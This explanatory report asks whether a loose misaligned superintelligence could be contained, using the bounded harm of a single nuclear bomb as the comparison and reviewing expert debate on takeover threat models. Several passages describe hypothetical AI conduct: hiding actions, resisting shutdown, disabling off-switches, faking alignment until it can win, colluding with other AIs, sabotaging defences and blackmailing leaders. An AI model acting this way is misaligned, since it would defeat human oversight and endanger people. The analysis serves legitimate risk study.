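# Could a misaligned superintelligence be contained once loose? The comparison with a single nuclear weapon

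## What a single nuclear weapon does, and what "loose" means for an AI

One nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but its damage has a limit that physicists can calculate in advance. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the same would be true of a single AI that outperformed every human, pursued aims its makers never intended and had escaped their control. Some expect a disaster that governments, companies and other AI systems would eventually bring under control, while others expect the harm to keep growing, possibly until no humans were left.

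### Why one bomb's harm has a limit

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei such as uranium. Each split nucleus releases neutrons that can split others, so the reaction multiplies for about a millionth of a second. The energy released then blows the fuel apart, and the reaction stops because too many neutrons escape without splitting more nuclei. The bomb can't release more energy than its fuel contains. It also doesn't build another bomb or adapt to how people respond.

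The bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 released as much energy as 12,000 to 15,000 tons of TNT and destroyed about five square miles, according to the publisher's summary of *The Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*. The complete fission of roughly one kilogram of uranium releases that much energy.

The number of dead is much less certain than the energy. The lowest common figure, 66,000, comes from a 1946 study by the Manhattan Engineer District, the army organisation that built the bomb. Warbird Forum, a personal history site that reports this figure, also describes a later city-sponsored survey that gathered the names of 88,800 people who were in Hiroshima at the beginning of August 1945 and died before the end of the year. Atomic Archive's *How Many Were killed?* gives 78,000, which Japanese authorities estimated six months after the attack. The city's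 own estimate is about 140,000 deaths by the end of 1945, about 40% of the people there at the time, and the publisher's summary gives a range of 90,000 to 166,000 for the first two to four months. The estimates differ partly because they use different cut-off dates, and only about half of the victims died on the first day. The remaining uncertainty is probably permanent, and UCLA's *Hiroshima and Nagasaki Death Toll* says nobody will ever know the real number because the destruction made an orderly count impossible.

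Three days later, a more powerful bomb killed fewer people in Nagasaki, about 74,000 by that city's estimate. UCLA's account attributes the difference to terrain, since Hiroshima lies on a flat delta and mountain ridges shielded much of Nagasaki.

A bigger bomb does more damage, but by less than one might guess. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the standard American handbook, gives the rule for blast:

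$$d = d_1 \times W^{1/3}$$

Here $d_1$ is the distance at which a one-kiloton bomb produces a given blast pressure, $W$ is the yield in kilotons, and $d$ is the distance at which the larger bomb produces the same pressure, if its burst height is scaled up in the same way. The cube root appears because the energy spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of distance. A bomb with 1,000 times the yield therefore reaches 10 times as far and covers 100 times the area. Hiroshima's five square miles would become about 500 for a 15-megaton bomb, roughly the largest the United States ever tested. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* puts the yield of a typical strategic warhead at ten or more times Hiroshima's, and ten times the yield gives a little over twice the radius.

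The rule covers only blast. Fire can burn out the whole blasted area, according to the same work, and a weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere can damage electronics over a far wider region through an electromagnetic pulse. Radiation causes illness for decades. None of these effects feeds on itself without end, so one weapon does bounded harm, meaning harm that does not grow by itself and has an upper limit people can estimate in advance.

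The comparison with AI concerns a single nuclear weapon, not a nuclear war. In a war, the harm comes from hundreds or thousands of weapons, as people answer one launch with another. Each warhead still follows the cube-root rule, even as the conflict escalates. A single detonation could start such a war, and you could then infer very little about the total harm from the limit on the first bomb.

### The calculation that ruled out igniting the air

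This limit was not obvious before 1945. Edward Teller, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, raised the possibility that the heat of a fission bomb might make nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make the next layer of air fuse too, so that the atmosphere itself became the fuel. The physicist Hans Bethe dismissed the idea at once, while their colleague Arthur Compton took it seriously. By the first test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi was taking joke bets on the end of the world, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Bethe later recalled the physicists already knew that igniting the atmosphere was impossible.

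The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report in August 1946, a year after the test. It is not clear whether the same reasoning had reassured everyone beforehand. The report compares how much energy fusion adds to a patch of hot air each second with how much the patch loses in that time. The burning can spread if the gain is larger than the loss at some temperature, and otherwise it goes out.

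To estimate the energy gained, they looked mainly at collisions between nitrogen nuclei, the most dangerous reaction available in air. Nobody had measured how often such collisions lead to fusion, so they assumed that nuclei react whenever they touch and used a high estimate of the energy each reaction releases. Energy is lost because hot nuclei share it with the surrounding electrons, which radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes without warming anything nearby. Even with the pessimistic assumptions about nitrogen, the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature they considered.

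The margin shrank as the temperature rose towards 10 million electronvolts (more than 100 billion degrees), which the report calls disquieting. But the bomb would also have to heat a large enough region, because fast particles from the fusion reactions would otherwise escape before giving up their energy. To heat the sphere of air the physicists considered, nearly 60 metres in radius, to that temperature, more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material would have to burn completely, compared with about a kilogram at Hiroshima. In a still larger fireball, the escaping radiation would collide with electrons and carry off even more of their energy.

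The report ends by describing further work as "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. It also notes that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, re-examined the question and found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a nuclear detonation. Igniting the sea would take about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it holds, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

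A bomb and its surroundings, which make poor fuel, both limit the harm it can do. A threat that can spread needs outside conditions that let it last and multiply, such as hosts for a virus or running computers for an AI. The physicists of 1946 could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere because nitrogen nuclei behave the same way whatever anyone does to stop them. Where they lacked a measurement, they could use the worst value physics allows, but nobody has an agreed worst value for an opponent that can change its methods.

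### What it means for an AI to be loose

A superintelligence is an AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. It is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A misaligned AI need not be malicious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin always placed in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The same kind of error could be dangerous in a far more capable system, which might hide what it was doing or resist being switched off so that it could keep pursuing the wrong goal.

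An AI is loose when it is running and its developer can no longer direct it or shut it down. A copy on a server that the developer cannot reach is loose, and so is a system on the developer's own machines if it has disabled every means of stopping it. A chatbot that threatens a user is not loose, because its operator can turn it off.

Official documents instead use the term "loss of control", with somewhat different meanings. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The code is voluntary, as CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, explains, but providers who follow it must always assess four risks, including loss of control. The *International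 AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Its 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that the EU code does not imply that the loss is irreversible.

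If an AI counts as out of control only when recovery is ruinously expensive or impossible, the definition partly settles whether people could contain it. In this report, "loose" follows the EU code, which leaves open whether anybody could stop the AI once its developer had failed to.

"Loose" also leaves open who is in charge. Stix and colleagues found that in American defence documents, "loss of control" can mean that an adversary has gained control of a nuclear weapon. A stolen bomb does nothing until its new owner acts. An AI that thieves had copied and were directing would be in a similar position. The hard case is an AI that acts without anyone directing it.

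That is only the extreme case of what people call loss of control. The *Singapore Consensus* includes people passively ceding control to AI systems as well as systems actively undermining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose some of it to software far below superintelligence. On that definition, loss of control has been happening for a long time. The definition is reasonable, but it does not help much with the question of whether one escaped system could be contained.

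Confinement means keeping an AI inside a controlled system. Containment means limiting the harm from an AI that is already loose and regaining control of it. Prevention is the broadest term and covers anything that keeps an AI from escaping, whether confinement, better alignment or not building the system. People who work with dangerous viruses use "containment" for the sealed laboratory, which would be confinement here, and this causes a lot of confusion.

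Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, criticizes existing work for concentrating almost entirely on alignment and prevention, and sets out what might come after them. He divides the response into "containment" and "threat neutralization". He uses "containment" in a narrower sense than the one above, to mean stopping the incident by cutting off what the AI depends on, such as data centres, networks and power. The AI may survive this in a restricted state, so threat neutralization has to remove the danger before anyone restores the services, or the incident will start again. The response to a nuclear explosion has no equivalent of this second step, because the weapon cannot explode again.

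Stix and colleagues use "bounded" in a different sense. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using economic cost as a rough proxy for both. They call a loss of control "Bounded" if it causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "Strict" if it is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be. An AI disaster could thus be bounded in their sense because people managed to stop it, even if nobody could have predicted its limits as they can a bomb's. Much of the disagreement over a loose superintelligence concerns this difference between harm that can be stopped and harm whose limits are known in advance.

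Experts also disagree about whether any of this will happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some consider outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible. Others do not, because they think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but still recommends that governments keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible. These arguments mostly concern whether a dangerous AI would ever get loose, and much less what would happen if one did.

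### Nuclear comparisons in the public debate

Arguments about AI often mention nuclear weapons, but usually for purposes other than comparing one disaster with another. In *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, a column for India's *Business Standard*, Jagannathan (2026) ranks unchecked AI above nuclear proliferation as a threat. He argues that states have held back from using nuclear weapons since 1945 but sees no such restraint in the AI race, and he wants global regulation stronger than the non-proliferation treaty. Much of the harm he has in mind is gradual, such as lost jobs and automated crime. Gruetzemacher compares automatic cut-offs for AI accidents to the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor.

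Kluth's Bloomberg Opinion column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, is about the race between companies and between the United States and China. He starts with J. Robert Oppenheimer's comparison of the two Cold War powers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. He thinks this is too hopeful for AI, because rivals who face each other repeatedly can settle into stable deterrence, and nothing about AI is stable yet. He prefers the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline, where an accident may kill both. But he thinks all the Cold War models fail in one respect, because their players were humans handling a technology that could not act on its own. "But what happens when the AI models themselves become players?" he asks. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who uses North Korea as his comparison,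 starts with an adversary that can act on its own.

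## The case that stronger defenders would contain it

Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then also working at OpenAI, published *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* in January 2025. His sixth thought is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He deliberately stated all six without hedges, but his argument for this one adds several qualifications that change the claim.

### North Korea and relative power

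Barak calls Kim Jong Un probably one of the most misaligned people who ever lived. By the estimates he uses, North Korea has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and probably chemical and biological weapons. Two hundred years ago a state with that arsenal might have ruled the world, but today North Korea is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per person. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, not on its absolute power.

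If Barak is right, the danger from a superintelligence depends on who else has comparable AI, and no level of intelligence is fatal in itself. He accepts that if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, "we'd be doomed". He is optimistic only about a world where many companies and governments have superintelligent AI and most of it does what people want.

In Barak's picture, this limit on harm comes from the opposition, so it changes as the opposition gets stronger or weaker, unlike a bomb's limit, which is the same whoever is on the other side.

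The North Korean example shows that stronger rivals can keep a hostile power from taking over, but it is much weaker evidence about how many people that power could kill if it stopped caring about the consequences. Poverty and isolation stop North Korea from dominating its neighbours, but they would not protect Seoul from a warhead. Seoul relies largely on deterrence, since Kim presumably wants to stay alive and in power and would probably lose both if he launched a nuclear attack. An AI with copies on many machines might have no capital city to retaliate against and might not care about losing some of the copies.

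### Attackers, defenders and compute

Barak measures intelligence in units of compute, which he admits is an oversimplification. People can use compute to attack others, to keep others safe, or for neutral purposes such as making money. Today's order survives because police, armies and other protective institutions have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states. Superintelligence would make each unit of compute more useful to both sides, and Barak expects the same balance to hold if defenders keep their lead. In a later comment he explains that he is thinking of the total intelligence each group controls, not of AIs as individuals.

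The two sides need not gain equally from better AI, and Barak allows for that. The relevant quantity is the offence–defence balance, meaning how much defensive effort is needed to cancel one unit of attacking effort. Call it $k$. If attackers use a share $A$ of the world's compute and defenders a share $D$, the defence holds when

$$D > k \times A$$

Barak gives no figures, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose attackers have 1% of all compute, defenders have 5%, and the remaining 94% does ordinary work. The defence holds as long as one unit of attack takes fewer than 5 units to cancel. If it took 8, the defenders would need 8% of compute, and governments could take the missing 3 points from ordinary work. A defence that starts too small can therefore grow, if someone notices the problem in time to act.

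Suppose one developer holds 30% of the world's compute, and its models are all misaligned in the same way because they come from the same training. If those models could use all of that compute to attack, the original 5% spent on defence would be far too little, since each unit of defence would have to cancel six units of attack. Even if everyone else stopped all ordinary work and put the other 70% into defence, they would have only 2.3 units for each unit of attack. At a balance of 5, where it takes five units of defence to cancel one of attack, a modest defence came close to a tie in the earlier case, but here the rest of the world would lose.

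| Units of defence needed per unit of attack | Largest attacking share that 5% of compute can hold off | Largest attacking share that all remaining compute can hold off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 1% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1% |

The last column is $1/(1+k)$, which falls quickly as $k$ grows. When attacking takes much less compute than defending, a misaligned AI needs only a small share of all compute to overcome the defenders, however seriously the rest of the world takes the threat.

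The 30% is an upper estimate of what the misaligned models could use. Most of a developer's machines would be busy with customers' work, and people would probably notice if they all stopped. The developer could also cut the power if it realised in time, and the models would then have only the machines they had reached elsewhere. But some of the world's defenders would be running on the same developer's models, and those defenders would change sides or stop working.

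A ratio of compute also leaves out software quality. A group with much better software is stronger than another with the same hardware. Barak's measure works best when everyone's AI is about equally good, which his critics doubt.

He asks for a wide margin, though. In the comments under *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* he says misaligned systems must be "completely dominated", as North Korea is by the United States, and not roughly matched, as Russia is. The United States has thousands of nuclear warheads and North Korea has dozens, so by that standard the 5-to-1 lead in the example would not be comfortable.

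### Why very large attacks might be harder

Barak also expects the effort an attack requires to rise faster than the damage it does. He argues that killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing a thousand in many small ones. Damage plotted against effort would form an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening out as each further gain takes more and more effort. The offence–defence balance stretches or squeezes this curve sideways, so attackers with an advantage reach the same damage with less effort. The curve still flattens near the top, which is why Barak thinks it would be extremely hard to kill everyone.

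Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to the terrorism example. Terrorists may gain less publicity or political effect from each additional death, and so may never have tried very hard to kill as many people as possible. In that case, enormous attacks are rare because of what terrorists want, not because of how hard such attacks are to carry out. Greenblatt thinks the Covid-19 pandemic suggests that enormous harm can take very little effort, at least for anyone who finds a laboratory leak plausible.

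Barak doubts that intelligence is what attackers lack. He argues that at Pearl Harbor, and in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 7 October 2023, better intelligence would have helped the defenders most. He adds that the attackers might never have struck if they had been better at predicting the results, which more often than not set back their own aims. This is a good point about human attackers, but it doesn't carry over easily to an AI. An AI that was better at predicting results would hold off from attacks that were going to fail and go ahead with those that would succeed, so defenders would get fewer warnings from botched attempts.

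### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn balls that were beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been like this. They require material that is very hard to produce, so only states have built them. If anyone had been able to make one at home from common materials, cities might not have survived the discovery, and nobody could have known in advance whether that would be possible.

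Bostrom's argument depends heavily on the words "by default", which refer to a world like the present one, where governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, states can't reliably cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. With enough people, a few will want to cause destruction for its own sake. *AI Safety in a Vulnerable World*, an online essay that builds on Bostrom's paper, says that one such person with the right technology could be enough to end civilisation. It adds that the person needn't want that outcome, as long as they are willing to risk it to defend themselves or pursue their own interests. One remedy Bostrom considers is constant surveillance of everyone.

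Barak rejects the hypothesis for two reasons. First, he argues that if well-behaved superintelligences have most of the compute, they will discover each dangerous technology before the misaligned ones do, and people will have time to prepare. Second, he thinks governments have more capacity for prevention than Bostrom assumes. In 2020, a year after Bostrom's paper, they mobilised quickly against Covid-19 and imposed harsh restrictions on their own citizens. In the comments, Barak says that in an extreme case they might again shut people in their homes for weeks or months and hand out gas masks while they worked out a solution.

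The pandemic is weak support for this. Governments restricted people's movements after the virus had spread, whereas Bostrom's problem is to stop the one person who would release it. Another commenter replied that the measures worked only because the disease wasn't deadlier, that fighting a pandemic takes far more resources than starting one, and that governments used up a lot of political goodwill they may need next time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, has used the pandemic to argue the opposite of Barak. He says that even after a disaster on that scale, governments did not shut down the laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences against the next pandemic. Barak's first reason depends on this kind of preparation, because a warning from friendly AIs is useful only if people act on it.

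The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is the raw power it will give people, because it will make dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not any AI gets out of control. Barak's model can include this danger because it sorts compute by use, so a perfectly obedient AI working for a murderer counts as part of the attack. But defenders would then have to hold off hostile people and misaligned AIs together, and $A$ would be larger than it would be for the escaped systems alone.

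### A hundred years of inventions in five

A commenter replying to Barak expects superintelligent AIs to produce about 100 years' worth of ordinary technological progress in 5 years, including many very lethal technologies, and predicts that the aligned AIs will fail to defend against at least one. The aligned AIs would need enough warning and a successful defense every time, because attackers need to succeed only once. People have so far survived one such technology, nuclear weapons, with a few very close calls. The commenter doubts that they would survive several more arriving within a few years of each other.

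If defenders had a 95% chance of handling each new technology in time, and the outcomes were independent, they would handle all of ten technologies about 60% of the time and all of twenty about 36% of the time. At 99%, they would handle all ten about 90% of the time. The outcomes would probably not be independent, because a defence that works against one engineered disease may well help against another, and a civilisation that has just survived one attack will be more alert for the next. That makes the defenders' chances better than these figures, though it is hard to say by how much.

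Barak answered that the argument treats the offence–defence balance as infinite, and he saw no reason to believe that. The commenter had not meant to claim it was infinite. What defence requires can be finite and still out of reach. If an asteroid had been heading for Earth in 1825, some amount of effort and knowledge would have stopped it, but people could not have produced either in a few years. Some technologies may also be impossible to defend against once used. The commenter's example is vacuum decay, a speculative event in which a change in the state of empty space would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If anyone could set it off, the only defence would be to stop them beforehand.

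In terms of the inequality, the commenter argues that $k$ differs between technologies and that the worst value decides the result. Attackers can pick the technology with the highest $k$, while defenders have to divide $D$ among all of them. Defenders could then lose even if the average balance favoured them.

### Engineered disease

Greenblatt thought the clearest public example of a threat that might be close to existential was mirror bacteria, hypothetical engineered microbes whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. He thought that perhaps 50 specialists trying to do as much damage as possible could in principle create them if nobody stopped them, and that most of humanity would probably die. In a footnote he added that American intelligence agencies might easily stop such a plot if they tried.

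Barak, who says he isn't an expert in biology, replied that if 50 specialists were trying to cause the damage and 5,000 were trying to foresee and prepare for it, "we have a good shot". Greenblatt wasn't convinced that 100 to 1 was enough. He thought it might take more than 5,000 specialists to keep the death toll below 30%, because medicine could protect people for a while but would not save the plants they depend on, and keeping people at home would not help much. He said the imbalance was possibly well over 100 to 1 for some intermediate period of technological development.

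Others in the discussion also disagreed with him. One commenter thought such an organism would be too hard to build and that people could eventually counter it, but accepted that there were probably easier routes to a comparable disaster. These numbers are guesses by two people, one of whom disclaims any expertise, about a technology that doesn't exist, and none of them is based on an experiment or a detailed model.

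Even so, the guesses show that Barak's 5,000 specialists are reassuring only if hostile compute is extremely scarce. At a balance of 100, the last row of the table, a world that spent 5% of its compute on defence could hold off attackers who had at most 0.05% of the world's compute, and attackers with more than 1% could defeat everyone else combined.

They also disagreed about the flat end of the S-curve. Barak guessed that destroying 99% of the population would be at least ten times as hard as destroying 90%. Greenblatt thought it would be more like twice as hard. He also pointed out that an AI that wanted power might not need to kill even 90%, and that surviving an attack of that size wouldn't comfort most people. Barak agreed that this was not reassuring and said he had been making a general point about the shape of the curve.

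Greenblatt gave an example of why the last few per cent may not protect anyone. Suppose an AI controls 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of everybody else's. The others are left with about 0.05% of the original total, so the AI now has twice as much as all of them together and can outgrow them. A curve that flattens at the top prevents extinction only if the survivors can recover faster than the attacker. Barak's argument starts from relative power, but an attack changes the ratio of power as well as causing damage, which weakens his argument here.

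Greenblatt agrees that people might be able to win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans. He guesses that at the limit of technology, defenders wouldn't be at much of a disadvantage, though defence might require extreme measures, such as having everyone live in sealed, laboratory-grade buildings. If a rogue AI did take over, he doubts it would kill every human. He disagrees with Barak mostly about the dangerous period before defences catch up.

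### Whether most of the strongest systems would be aligned

The argument so far assumes that the defenders have more compute than the attackers and AIs they can trust. One commenter agreed with Barak that the vulnerable world hypothesis is probably false, and that things would probably be fine if many projects and nations reached superintelligence in parallel and most of their AIs were aligned at any given time. But the commenter expected AI power to be much more concentrated than that. They also thought that misaligned AI is easier to make than aligned AI, so companies that put in the effort to align their systems would fall behind, and the most powerful AIs at any moment would be misaligned.

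Barak agreed that control of compute would be crucial. He hopes compute will be like money and weapons today, mostly held by institutions that respond at least somewhat to what the public wants. He disputed the claim about falling behind because he expects customers to want AIs that reliably follow instructions, which would let companies earn more by spending more on alignment.

The reply was that an AI pretending to be aligned would also be very useful, or would at least look useful until it was too late. It might even be more diligent than an honest AI if it had worked out that being helpful was the best way to gain power. The market rewards behaviour that customers can see, which supports Barak's argument for faults that show up in daily use, but not for an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to win.

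A further objection is that AIs, unlike people, can be copies of one another, so if one copy is misaligned the rest probably are too. Another commenter replied that this applies within a company, but that different companies' AIs would have different values. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, is less hopeful that they would differ, since even hundreds of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. If he is right, the bad case is worse than one developer with 30% of the compute, because nearly all the companies' AIs could have the same fault.

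### Buterin's defences and the replies to them

Demski was commenting on a dispute about *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In one of its endings, the fictional company OpenBrain wrongly believes it has aligned its superintelligence, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, replied in July 2025 with *My response to AI 2027*. He accepts much of the scenario for the sake of argument but disputes that ending, in which humans have become almost helpless.

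His main complaint is that the scenario gives the attacker miraculous technology and leaves everyone else with the technology of 2025. If the strongest AI can turn the world's forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters against disease by then. He finds it implausible that people in a world that had cured cancer and ageing by 2029 would have no wearable device in mid-2030 that could make and inject treatments for any infection as it arrived. New manufacturing methods would let people make much of this locally. He also wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them.

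Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that hunt down the wolves. Police and armies need a central authority, which a powerful AI could capture and use to attack. Air filters in a million buildings are much harder to turn against their owners. Barak, by contrast, counts policing and armour together as defence. Buterin's argument suggests that $D$ should leave out any defences the attacker could take over.

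He says his arguments about biology don't cover mirror life, which was also Greenblatt's hard case, or the mosquito-sized killer drones in the scenario. He also says a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. He expects superintelligence later than 2027, and he says his arguments get stronger the longer it takes to arrive.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular attack by preparing for it, but he doubts there would be such a rival. In the bad ending of AI 2027, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so people have no loyal AIs to run at home. The first superintelligences may also use their lead to arrange mergers or to drive competitors out of business with better products. He made the point more starkly in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000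 Hours, where he described a world of AI power directed by the values of "one to 10 minds". He shares Buterin's preference for armour where there is a choice, but thinks armour isn't enough against superintelligence, just as societies have to catch murderers because they can't make everyone impossible to kill.

He proposes instead that the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned, and that it may be acceptable if weaker ones are not. This is almost exactly Barak's condition. Both men think a misaligned superintelligence could be survivable if it were heavily outmatched, but they disagree about whether it would be outmatched.

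Having several misaligned superintelligences instead of one might not help. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, expects them to be able to cooperate in overthrowing humanity and then divide the gains. Someone suggested that one of them might get a better deal by siding with humans against the others, in return for most of the resources in the reachable universe. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce such a deal, or even check that it was genuine, so the AI would break it as soon as it no longer needed them.

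Demski raises the possibility of sabotage. If all the best AIs are misaligned and allied, the filters, sensors and medicines will come from them, and they could withhold whichever one would stop their plan. Tom Davidson, who also studies how AI might take over, thinks people could catch this. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a good idea that the AI left out, that would be suspicious, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson grants that OpenBrain probably wouldn't go to that much trouble.

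Kokotajlo thinks the test would rarely give a clear answer, and he compares it to how the public judges OpenAI today. Outside experts could list ten reforms that would stop the company from gaining unaccountable power, and he doubts it is carrying out any of them, yet this hasn't convinced people that the company is evil. An AI could likewise fund plenty of impressive defensive work and neglect the few projects that mattered. Finnveden objects that a company has far more power over its own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. He thinks a better comparison would be the American government and most of civil society demanding the reforms. Kokotajlo agrees that things would be different if everybody at the company distrusted the AI, but in his scenario the leadership trusts it and only a few junior employees are worried.

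The remaining disagreement is about how far a defender can lag behind the misaligned AI and still contain it. Kokotajlo fears that a defender six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI could think of an attack that the weaker one hadn't prepared for. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead and at least one of them had an aligned AI, but he expects the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months. Davidson thinks six months is short compared with the years either side would need to roll out its physical infrastructure.

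## The case that the physical world limits the damage

Davidson's point about physical infrastructure would hold even if no other AI opposed the escaped one. An escaped AI is software running on other people's computers. To hold territory or kill large numbers of people, it has to act in the physical world, and several writers argue that this would be slow, conspicuous and likely to fail, however intelligent the AI was.

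### Three routes to military power

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) asks what a rogue AI would need to overthrow governments by force. Steckler is a former US Army aviation officer who now works at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. He thinks recent cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking companies warrant serious concern, but he doubts they are early stages of a military takeover like the one in a scenario by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, where rogue agents gain control of an AI company that armies have come to depend on. The AI would have to want to take over and be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to give it that power. He grants the motive for the sake of argument and concentrates on the other two conditions.

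In the most common scenario, the AI seizes weapons that armies already own. The US military has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. It has thousands of combat aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships, tens of thousands of tactical vehicles and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is guarded or locked up, has no internet connection and needs people to operate it. Steckler, one of hundreds of company commanders, was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most of today's "AI-enabled" drones still have human pilots, and crews have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

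An AI could therefore take over the existing force only after the military had replaced much of it with machines that don't need people. Steckler expects this replacement to be slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete, and the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019.

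The AI could also build its own arsenal by constructing automated factories, taking over existing ones or persuading people to do the manufacturing. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) gives some idea of how hard this would be. It sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight categories, using autonomous drones as its example. The best object-recognition models that can run on small devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and reasoning models on a drone decide far too slowly for battle. Mass production would also need substitutes for Chinese components, and those substitutes don't exist yet.

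Only some of the eight obstacles would slow an AI that was building its own weapons. It would face the same physics and shortage of parts as the Pentagon. But the Army needed twelve years to replace a fitness test, mostly because of logistics, second thoughts and intervention by Congress, and a rogue AI with its own factory could avoid much of that delay. Political and bureaucratic delays do more to keep AI out of existing weapons than to stop it from making new ones. Still, the AI would have to work without a government's budget or legal authority, and a large arms factory is hard to hide.

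The AI might also convince armed forces not to fight. It could threaten, blackmail or win over leaders until they ordered their troops to stand down, or gain control of something so dangerous, such as the American nuclear arsenal, that resistance seemed too risky. Steckler's figures on tanks and bases matter least here, because soldiers who obey an order to stay in barracks aren't using them. But every level of command would have to comply. People can also act on false information without being threatened, as nearly happened in spring 2026 when, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, an AI-assisted intelligence report almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

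### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and with people in control. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they split intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how far it can change the world around it. An AI could be capable of designing a better factory, for example, without owning one. Narayanan and Kapoor think humans owe their power more to tools than to raw intelligence.

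Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from how slowly people adopt new technology. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and reorganise their workers. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours, but self-driving cars have taken over two decades, because mistakes on the road can kill people and so developers have to expand their tests cautiously. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns and regulation to keep AI's spread slow wherever errors have serious consequences.

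In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI could become all-powerful just by rewriting its code. It is less useful for judging a loose superintelligence, because they think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent and say they don't know what will come after the world they describe. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

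Slowing harm is different from limiting it. Electricity was slow to transform factories, but it did transform them. If an AI needs ten years to build what it wants, people have ten years to notice and stop it, but the delay doesn't limit the damage if they fail.

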